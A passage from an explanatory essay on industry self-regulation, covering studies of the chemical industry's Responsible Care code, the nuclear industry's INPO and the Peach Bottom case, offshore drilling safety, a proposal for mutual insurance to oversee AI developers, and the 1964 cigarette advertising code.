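Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. At first there was no deadline for putting the practices in place, and only a consultant saw the results for individual companies. Nash describes how the association gradually tightened these rules. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of slow members to a committee of its board. In 2000 it decided to rank members on parts of the code and send all members the ranking. From 1994 a company could also invite a team to verify its management systems. Industry managers sat on these teams, and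 the company owned the report. About half the members had gone through the process by July 2000.

The association expelled no members in the code's first decade. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Member companies could barely detect each other's breaches and had little to threaten violators with.

King and Lenox explain how such a code might work anyway. Executives met regularly, so a chief executive whose company lagged might be embarrassed in front of the others. Managers might come to see a clean plant as part of their job. Members could also teach one another cheaper ways to cut waste, which firms would adopt for their own benefit. If these forces were strong enough, members should have cleaned up faster than other chemical firms.

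### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested this with reports from 3,606 factories, which belonged to about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. Adding up pounds of emissions would have been misleading, because some chemicals on the government's list are weapons of war and others are food colourings. They therefore calculated a factory's emissions as

*E = Σ w_c e_c*

where *e_c* is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that it released and *w_c* is the chemical's weight. The weight is 1 divided by the number of pounds at which an accidental spill calls for emergency action. A pound of arsenic counts as 1, and a pound of isopropyl alcohol as 1/5,000. King and Lenox then estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far it was above or below that level.

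The firms that belonged in 1990 were dirtier by this measure than others in the same line of business, and tended to work in dirtier lines of business. Members were also larger, more concentrated on chemicals, and better known to the business students whom King and Lenox surveyed. Well-known companies may have joined to protect their reputations, and dirty ones may have used the code as cover. But members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

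The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but separating members from non-members weakens the case that the code caused the drop. In one comparison, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while the members' rate rose by about 2.

The estimates below compare members with non-members. A negative number means members did worse, and an asterisk marks a result that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

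| Comparison | Main model | With fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in relative emissions, 1990–1996, by firm (points on the score) | −0.045* | −0.070 |
| The same, by factory | −0.021* | −0.009 |
| Change after 1989 in the yearly rate of emission cuts, by firm (percentage points) | −9.1* | −10.8* |
| The same, by factory | −7.4* | −8.6* |

Fixed effects compare each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as a habit of careful reporting. In the first two rows, the members' shortfall is no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox add fixed effects. But those rows start in 1990, when the founding members had already joined, so the estimate depends only on firms that joined or left later. There were few of these, since membership in the sample grew only from 130 firms to 160. The last two rows start in 1987, so they include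 every founding member before and after the code began, and the shortfall remains significant.

This is good evidence that members did not clean up faster than their rivals, but weaker evidence that the code made them slower. There were few earlier years to compare against, and factories had only just begun to report. Members might also have been running out of cheap improvements. King and Lenox could not measure output directly, so they used the number of employees as a stand-in for size.

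A comparison between members and non-members also cannot show what the industry would have emitted without the code. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards firms outside it. If that attention led those firms to pollute less, the code helped the people living near them, but it would look less effective in the comparison. The same would happen if members taught their suppliers to pollute less. On the other hand, non-members may have begun cutting emissions faster for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care, such as the new public record of their emissions.

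The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought the earlier study had not properly accounted for who joins the programme. They also distrusted the production ratio it had used to estimate changes in a factory's size. A factory whose output fell by 20% was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might write 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons a company might join Responsible Care that were unrelated to the plant under study. For example, if local politics in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up a plant there, joining the code costs Dow less. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing there has changed. By comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the code, they hoped to isolate the effect of membership. The method fails if Dow uses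 what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, though their statistical checks were meant to detect that.

The draft found no reduction in pollution at members' plants. In several versions of the analysis, their air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, was 7% to 9% higher than it would have been outside the code. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of cuts.

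The exact figure deserves some caution because it changed so much between versions. In the draft's raw data, air pollution per employee even fell faster at members' plants than at others, by 11.8% a year compared with 2.6% between 1990 and 2000. The case against the code therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. Still, two teams adjusted for these differences using different methods, and neither found that membership reduced pollution.

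### Accidents inside the fence

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they found 304 workplace accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 at other plants, but members' plants may have been more dangerous to begin with. To allow for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which the law was already forcing firms to cut. A firm with a high share had to spend the money anyway, so it could join the code at little extra cost. They assume that this share has no effect of its own on accidents, because the required equipment burns or absorbs gases on their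 way out of the plant, while preventing accidents depends on things like machine guards and pressure control.

They estimated that members' plants had 1.32 accidents a year per 100 plants with the code and would have had 4.31 without it, a reduction of 69%. The evidence for this is fairly weak by the usual statistical standards, and they found no clear effect on fatal accidents. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

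Some of the estimates are inconsistent. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also looked separately at 212 of the 304 accidents, mainly leaks, fires, explosions and breaches of safety rules that the code covered. For these alone, the model gives a rate of 6.70 per 100 plants without the code, which is higher than its rate for all accidents, even though that total includes them. The code may well have prevented accidents, but the 69% figure is unreliable.

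If the code reduced accidents but not pollution, one explanation is that firms cut the harms that also hurt them. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, damage its plant and raise its insurance costs, while fumes that drift over a town cost the company much less. Barnett and King found that an average accident, which injured three or four employees, lowered the company's share price by about 1.4% within five days, and that a death lowered it by another 2.6%.

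Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a similar explanation but also point to a difference in cost. Managers can prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety, and workers have good reason to help. Cutting pollution usually requires buying equipment or redesigning a process. Accidents are therefore both cheaper to prevent than pollution and more harmful to the firm, and we cannot tell from the comparison which factor mattered more. A better test would use a harm that is cheap to prevent but falls only on outsiders.

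Nash summarises interviews held in 1995 at 16 medium-sized chemical companies, and the findings fit either explanation. Some managers said the code had changed little except their paperwork, while others said it had changed how they thought. But almost all had increased contact with neighbours, and all 16 companies now audited the firms that transported their chemicals and demanded more of their distributors. Talking to neighbours costs companies little and improves their image. A spill by a distributor can damage the manufacturer's name, and the distributor has to make most of the changes to prevent one.

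Manufacturers could also penalize distributors by taking their business elsewhere, as a handful of the 16 companies had done. Their association had no such penalty for its members. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners, citing Ford and General Motors, which announced in 1999 that their main suppliers must have certified environmental management systems.

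People living near a plant may benefit from fewer fires and leaks even if managers are thinking only of their workers and insurance. But the accident study counted only harm to people at work, so it would not include an accident that made 50 neighbours ill but injured no workers.

### How the code protected the industry's reputation

Firms in many industries suffer for one another's mistakes. Barnett and King cite research from the 1980s in which a drug recall by one company lowered the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them. Governments can spread the blame too. When American officials could not tell which companies had filled the country's toxic dumps, they charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up.

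Barnett and King measured this effect in the chemical industry before and after the code. They collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme. For each accident they looked at the share prices of other companies with chemical operations, from a sample of 735. A company's abnormal return on a given day is

*AR = R − (a + bR_m)*

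where *R* is the return on its shares, *R_m* is the return on the whole stock market, and *a* and *b* describe how the shares normally move with the market. Adding up the abnormal returns over five days gives an estimate of what the accident cost the company's investors.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the adoption of the code, it cost them about 1.1%. After 1989 the loss was negligible.

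The pattern of losses gives some idea of why. After 1989, an accident at a member's plant did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. But when another company had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than non-members', which suggests that investors did not treat membership as a sign of a safer company.

Barnett and King think communication is the most likely explanation. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. It also improved the emergency centre that put fire crews in touch with chemical experts. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had the same fears. But Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated, so this explanation is an inference. They checked whether investors had forgotten Bhopal and found no sign that they had. The damage from members' accidents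 was also still smaller after they controlled for the year, so a general change in investors' mood is an unlikely cause.

Firms outside the association thus benefited without doing any of the work, and theory predicts that members will leave in that situation. Most stayed, and Barnett and King say that they cannot fully explain why. Chemical companies buy a great deal from one another, so large members may have put pressure on smaller suppliers, but the only evidence for that is a few anecdotes. Olson's argument about large firms may be enough to explain it, since a company like DuPont had a great deal to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

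More important for people living near the plants, chemical companies seem to have received much of this benefit for explaining themselves well, whether or not they polluted less. In Canada, the association once asked a member to leave over the code. According to Moffet and colleagues, that company had neglected public outreach.

### Outside certification

By 2002 the American association's leaders had decided that the code needed an overhaul. Quality Digest lists their reasons: performance had levelled off in some areas, outsiders gave the code little recognition and wanted independent oversight, and only 25% of its requirements still went beyond what regulations required, down from 87% in the late 1980s. From 2005, members had to obtain certification from an outside auditor.

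Andrew King believed his research with Lenox had helped bring this about. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for his business school, Tuck, he wrote that the industry resisted their findings at first, then responded constructively with new leaders, outside verification and a system for disciplining members. As one sign that the changes were working, he cited a study he published with two colleagues in 2005, which found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. That study appeared in the year certification became compulsory, so it cannot show what effect the requirement had.

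Later studies were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with non-members before and after the programme introduced third-party certification. Certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their frequency or severity.

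Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. The result for emissions is harder to dismiss, because factories report those every year. It counts against the view that an outside auditor is enough to make a code work. Whether audits help may depend on what auditors check. The association's earlier verifiers had looked only at procedures, and a plant can follow every procedure and go on emitting as much as before. King and Lenox had called for informed outsiders who could impose penalties as well as audit, and they pointed to the nuclear industry's stronger scheme, which had the backing of a government regulator.

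Canada's programme moved to outside verification earlier, in 1994. Its members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues warn against giving the code all the credit, because over the same years the government introduced compulsory reporting, set legal limits on some substances and ran its own voluntary programme. Officials and environmentalists they interviewed did think the code had made all members cut emissions, when otherwise a few leaders might have made most of the cuts. This is difficult to check without a group of similar companies outside the code.

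### Other voluntary programmes

The American ski industry has an environmental programme called Sustainable Slopes. Barnett and King cite two studies, from 2004 and 2006, as finding no measurable improvement among the resorts that took part. They find it puzzling that ski resorts, like chemical firms, keep supporting programmes that do not seem to improve their conduct. They argue that researchers may have misjudged the programmes' purpose, since a code that calms the public can be worth supporting even if members behave as before.

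Programmes differ in who joins them and why. The comparison of four trade associations mentioned earlier covers only who joins, so it does not show whether a code made its members cleaner. The American textile industry's code, which Nash describes, had a different purpose from the chemical code. Textile makers wanted to distinguish their products from cheap imports, and joining was optional. About a third of the association's members took part, mostly companies that supplied brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. Customers might reward these firms individually, so the firms had less need to repair the whole industry's reputation.

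Barnett and King report that researchers have found better evidence of a working signal in the management standards of the International Organization for Standardization, which are aimed at buyers and suppliers. Barnett and King argue that a certificate is informative to buyers only if poor performers find it too costly to obtain, a credible auditor checks the holders, and buyers can reward them. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant and buys nothing from it cannot offer that reward.

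The clearest success Barnett and King mention is an agreement among hotel owners at Niagara Falls to limit development around the falls. It protected the scenery and made nearby hotels more likely to survive. Guests came for the view, so a hotel that helped spoil it would have driven away its own customers.

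## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit body through which American electricity companies inspect and grade one another's nuclear plants. They founded it in December 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island that March. Like the association behind Responsible Care, INPO has no legal authority over its members, but a bad report from it can be very costly.

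### Hostages of each other

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the core of one reactor partly melted. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, blamed human error, equipment faults and design problems. He also thought the accident had exposed weaknesses in how the whole industry trained staff, prepared for emergencies and learned from experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later the utilities created INPO.

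Before the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities mostly kept to themselves. Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and officials told him that each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". After the accident, the utilities saw that any one of them could ruin the rest. A utility in Illinois could run its reactors perfectly and still lose its investment after a meltdown in Pennsylvania, because voters would turn against nuclear power everywhere. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) counts 237 plants ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled, though some of the cancellations came before the accident.

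The utilities also faced the threat of stricter regulation. According to the National Academies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, was considering it while the industry built its own system.

When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the two then settled abruptly, under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. The paper also notes that in 1975 Congress made every operator liable for part of the damage from a major accident at any plant. But operators did not have to pay until an accident happened, and they did not start policing one another until after Three Mile Island.

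### Inspections, grades and insurance

The fullest public account of INPO's methods is *Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which studied INPO as a model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An INPO inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection alone. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take another week or two to write and review their report. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, watch the plant start up or shut down. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to aim only at satisfying them. It also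 pays its staff as much as the industry would, which a government agency can rarely do. Members pay dues based on how many reactors they own, and these dues funded a budget of $99 million in 2010.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Every year, its president meets privately with the 26 chief executives and reveals all the grades. About 40% of sites get a 1, slightly more get a 2, and 10% to 15% get a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. It also helps weak plants, including with staff on loan from other utilities. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one utility executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

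According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders, covers damage to a plant, decontamination of the site and the cost of interruptions to its power. Utilities pay lower premiums for plants with top grades. No utility has ever tried to leave INPO. A utility that left would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss cancelling its cover.

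NEIL's policies cover the owner's losses, not the neighbours'. The law caps what operators owe to outsiders, and the companies that insured operators against outsiders' claims did not receive INPO's reports, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. These gaps matter less for reactors than they would for chemical plants that release fumes, because an accident bad enough to contaminate a town would almost certainly wreck the reactor too. An insurer protecting the reactor therefore also protects the town.

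### The regulator behind the institute

Only the NRC can fine a utility or order it to close a plant. It keeps inspectors at the plants, and since 1990 they have had to read INPO's reports, though they may not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. INPO also tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC has rarely ordered a plant to close. In another report, GAO counted five operating plants that the NRC had shut down in 25 years, and thought the agency's decisions looked inconsistent because it had let other plants with similar problems keep running.

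The public cannot read INPO's reports. INPO argued in 1991 that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid, and that they would aim only to meet the legal minimum. This is plausible, but secrecy has a downside for outsiders. GAO found that over two years the NRC had dropped about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry in private. One would have described faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. The NRC had also cut back one type of special inspection, from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing something similar. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that a watchdog group later compared INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones and found operational problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed.

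### Peach Bottom

The hardest test of whether the utilities would discipline one of their own came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric ran and partly owned. Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out the history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later Pate called the plant's standards "unacceptably low", and INPO gave it a grade of 5. The managers reacted defensively. Pate wrote to the chief executive again, sent a small team to check on progress, and met the company's top two executives privately after operators mishandled a control rod. The NRC also criticised the management, and its chairman met the chief executive in November 1986. That autumn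 INPO improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4.

According to *Changing Business as Usual*, an INPO rating of 5 triggers a shutdown. But Peach Bottom stayed open for more than a year after getting that rating.

In late 1986 the company put six engineers from General Electric on the shifts to make its operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers without result, then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC (1988) later told Congress that the behaviour was pervasive and that supervisors had known about it. Witnesses told the company's own investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

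Accounts differ on how much INPO had to do with the shutdown. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's inspectors with reporting sleeping employees and prompting the NRC to act. But Pate's chronology doesn't mention sleeping operators until the shutdown, and his letter attributes the disclosure to the General Electric engineers. INPO had correctly identified poor supervision, but outsiders working alongside the operators exposed the worst of it.

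INPO was more forceful afterwards. The company's recovery plan put most of the blame on the plant's operators. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that improvements were unlikely to last unless headquarters changed as well. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, publicly rebuked the executives the next month, and a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1987) it was the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give. After its September inspection INPO gave the plant another 5. The chief executive asked why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

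Pate wrote to the company in January 1988 that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, all of which could make its position worse. Several top executives then lost their jobs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Rees for the claim that INPO brought down the chief executive and the chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letter itself was not a leak, since Pate asked the company to hand it over.

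The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history. Almost all of the cost therefore came from the plant's closure, which INPO could not have imposed. The other utilities did discipline a member, but they succeeded only three years after the first warning, once the regulator had closed the plant.

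Pate also advised the company to cut back its plans for extra monitors outside the normal chain of command. He thought the operators' resentment of the General Electric engineers had probably made their behaviour worse. He may have been right, but without those engineers the NRC might have learned about the sleeping much later.

### Did the institute make reactors safer?

American reactors have run better since 1979. According to Ellis, a typical plant went from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and from 63% of its possible output to 92%. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level.

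INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Every nuclear utility belongs to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry. The NRC, insurers and federal workplace inspectors also examined the same plants. Utilities had a commercial reason to improve too, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts.

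These figures mostly measure reliability and worker safety. The accidents that outsiders fear are so rare that a good record is only weak evidence that they are unlikely. An industry with a 2% chance of a serious accident each year would still have a 55% chance of going 30 years without one.

### Why other industries find it hard to copy

In a talk subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", Ellis first points to the crisis that all the utilities shared. They also had a strong leader in W. S. Lee of Duke Power and faced an ultimatum that made membership compulsory. Their reactors were nearly identical, so one plant's lessons applied to the others, and the utilities had no trade secrets to protect from visiting inspectors.

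Most utilities also served their own regions and competed little, although Ellis notes that this is changing. A utility that saved money by being careless could not use the savings to take a careful one's customers. In the repeated game described earlier, this removes *g*, the sales a cheat gains. With 26 firms and the same figures as before (*c* = 3, *R* = 5 and *δ* = 0.9), the other firms must have at least a 27% chance of catching a cheat each year if *g* is 2, but only 16% if *g* is zero. An inspection every two years would give about a 50% chance, if inspectors always recognised a breach. Reactors also run for decades, so their owners expect to deal with one another for a long time.

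### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven men died, and oil spread across the Gulf. The national commission that investigated wanted the oil industry to set up a body like INPO, in addition to stronger government regulation. It insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association.

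API wrote safety standards and also lobbied against regulation. Industry officials told the commission that its standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could already meet. The government had adopted many of these standards as law. API had also resisted for years a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety management system. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both.

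The oil industry created its new safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety, inside API anyway. McIntyre (2011), in *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry*, reported that the centre would belong to API's standards and certification arm, which API described as separately funded and subject to outside audits. A later National Academies report called for an organisation "with no advocacy role". It suggested making the centre independent and requiring every offshore company to join, according to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*.

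Even an independent centre would have had a harder job than INPO. Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* lists about 75 well operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 suppliers and other contractors, with different views of safety and different economic interests. Rigs move between sites, and their technology varies. Companies worried that inspectors from rival firms would see their secrets, and they wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not break competition law. But the government had an advantage it lacked with nuclear power, because it manages the oil under the seabed on the public's behalf and could have made membership a condition of drilling there.

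The centre has gained some influence through a different law, because federal rules now require audits of companies' safety systems and the centre accredits the auditors. By 2022 there were five accredited auditors, and the centre represented companies with about 75% of the industry's working hours, according to World Oil (2022).

Liability gave offshore companies less reason to prevent accidents than it might have. At the time of the blowout, the law capped a company's liability for damages at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs and cases such as gross negligence. Congress considered raising the cap, but smaller operators objected that they could not afford the insurance.

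### Insurers as enforcers for AI

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes an arrangement like the nuclear industry's for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI. He argues that a disaster at one developer could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear utilities, so they too have reason to police one another. He doubts they will do so unprompted, because each can free ride on the others' efforts.

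Trout would therefore have the law require a few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. They could not use a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such large policies, so the developers would have to form a mutual like NEIL. If they failed to, the government could make the insurance industry provide joint cover at a higher price. A mutual's members would lend it engineers, vote for its board and share the savings from fewer accidents. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals. Liability cover from an ordinary investor-owned insurer did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

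Trout answers several objections. Insurers have almost no data to price an AI catastrophe, and he concedes that they have handled unforeseen dangers badly, such as terrorism on the scale of 11 September 2001. But they could still charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale, or refuse cover to those without certain safeguards. Insurers might lobby to limit their clients' liability, though he cites a study that found little sign that insurers had influenced earlier changes to liability law. Private oversight might also weaken public oversight. Trout replies that the two can reinforce each other, but the NRC's reduced inspections make that worry reasonable.

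The nuclear precedent supports a weaker claim than his. INPO was inspecting plants before its grades began to affect premiums, so insurance strengthened an existing system. AI developers also lack most of the conditions on Ellis's list. They compete fiercely, guard their methods and have not been through a disaster together. A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, whereas an AI model could help someone attack a power grid without damaging its developer's property. The developer's losses would then depend on the courts, and a mutual with a $2 billion limit would have little reason to care whether the damage came to $3 billion or $300 billion.

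The price of insurance may not influence developers much either. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. At the same rates, $2 billion of coverage would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and a 20% discount for good safety would save a developer at most $40 million a year. A developer that expected to earn billions by releasing a model first would hardly notice the saving. Losing its insurance would matter far more, but only if the government was prepared to stop it from operating uninsured.

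## American advertising codes for cigarettes and spirits

Rivals can police advertisements more easily than pollution or reactor safety, because a company cannot advertise in secret. American cigarette makers and distillers both abandoned their advertising codes, even though easy detection should help a pledge last. The cigarette code gave an independent administrator the power to impose heavy fines, but the companies soon let enforcement lapse. The distillers kept their commercials off television for almost half a century, then dropped the ban about eight months after one company broke it.

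### The cigarette code of 1964

On 11 January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, published a report linking smoking to lung cancer and other diseases. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966) describes what followed. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a rule requiring a strong health warning on every pack and in every advertisement. At the commission's hearings in March, the industry argued that only Congress could make such a rule, and its lawyers announced that the companies were working on their own code. By early May, nine manufacturers had adopted it.

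*The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996) reports that the code's stated aims were to end fraudulent health claims and advertising aimed at young people, and to enforce both rules by screening advertisements in advance. Companies could not advertise in college newspapers or during television programmes meant mainly for people under 21. Models had to look at least 25, and athletes could not endorse a brand. Advertisements could not present smoking as essential to success or sexual attraction. The code did not require the health warning that the FTC wanted.

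The companies chose Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, as administrator. Neither he nor his staff could hold shares in a tobacco company. He could fine a company $100,000 for each violation and make the violation public.

Meyner reviewed 30 or 40 items a day and said he had demanded changes to most of the advertisements he saw. The Philip Morris Multifilter had to change its name because "Multifilter" suggested a health benefit. But many of the changes were tiny. Newport's jingle went from saying that the brand "smokes fresher" to saying that it "tastes fresher". For a Camel commercial that showed men flying through a hurricane and then lighting up, the company kept the pictures and recorded new narration, which cost about $400. Pontius concludes that most campaigns looked much the same as before, and partly blames Meyner, who had promised to judge the overall impression but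 instead objected to words and phrases. Meyner also let manufacturers decide which programmes appealed to people under 21, and did not check who was watching.

Pontius's account of the code's first months records no fines. Meyner had little need to impose one, because he could reject an advertisement before it ran. The fine was also small for companies that spent $1 million to $10 million a year advertising a single brand.

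The code removed some useful facts along with the misleading claims. To comply with it, American Tobacco stopped printing tar and nicotine figures on its Carlton and Montclair packs. A working paper from the Federal Trade Commission itself suggests that losing such information may have hurt smokers. In the late 1950s, when companies competed openly over tar and nicotine, the nicotine in an average cigarette fell by about 40% in less than four years. The decline stopped after the commission ended such advertising in 1960. However, weaker cigarettes may have helped smokers less than these figures suggest. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that in 2006 a federal judge found the companies had deceived the public about several matters, including the fact that low-tar brands did not significantly reduce harm.

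### Doing just enough to avert a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model how firms use voluntary pledges to pre-empt legislation. The firms first choose how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to spend time and money organising for a stricter law. If people organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard; otherwise, the voluntary measures stand. Because the firms can predict what the public will do, they restrain themselves just enough that organising is no longer worth the time and money.

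A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a strict law would be worth *V* to the public. A campaign for it costs *K* and succeeds with probability *q*. The firms can offer a code worth *v*, which the public keeps if the campaign fails. A campaign then improves the public's position by *q(V − v)* on average, so people will not bother with one if

*q(V − v) ≤ K*, or equivalently *v ≥ V − K/q*

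Let *V* be 100, *q* be 0.5 and *K* be 30. Without a code, the public would campaign and gain 20 on average, which is a half chance of 100, or 50, minus the campaign's cost of 30. A code worth 40 is enough to prevent the campaign, so the public gets 40 without spending anything. The firms also gain, because they supply 40 units of restraint instead of facing an even chance of having to supply 100. The table shows the results for other campaign costs, assuming that the firms' cost of restraint is proportional to its value to the public.

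| Cost of a campaign | Public's average gain if there is no code | Code needed to prevent a campaign | What the firms do | Public's average gain in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 80 | Offer nothing and fight the law | 40 |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | Offer a code worth 40 | 40 |
| 45 | 5 | 10 | Offer a code worth 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | None | Offer nothing, as nobody will campaign | 0 |

People who find it hard to organise therefore get a weak code or none. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some evidence for this. Firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals more in places where more people belonged to conservation groups.

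In this version a code never leaves the public worse off, but that depends on several assumptions. One is that a code does not affect a campaign's chance of success. If legislators treat the code as a reason to wait, and *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a campaign that costs 30 brings in only 25 on average. The firms can then prevent the campaign with a worthless code, and the public loses the 20 it would otherwise have gained on average. Another assumption is that people don't overestimate the code. If they think it is worth 40 and it is really worth 5, they give up a campaign that would have served them better.

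The model also works best for restraint that firms cannot easily undo, such as installed equipment. A company can break an advertising code with its next commercial. By then the public may have lost interest, and a new campaign could cost more than the one the code prevented. Firms also need to satisfy only the people who might campaign, who may not be the people they harm.

Tobacco companies have sometimes described this strategy in their own documents. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a plan to keep a "list of reasonable concessions" ready in case legislation looked likely. The planners hoped talks with the health ministry would settle the matter "for many years to come".

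### What the code did to federal action

The American cigarette code appeared after the FTC proposed its rule and before it decided on it, as the model would predict. The commission still ordered warnings in June 1964, to start on packs in January 1965 and in advertisements that July. Nor did the code stop the industry's opponents from organising. In July 1964 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and others formed a joint council against smoking.

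One explanation is that the code offered too little, since it left out the warning opponents wanted most. Another is that the FTC already had lawyers, a proposed rule and a date for hearings, so it did not need a public campaign to act.

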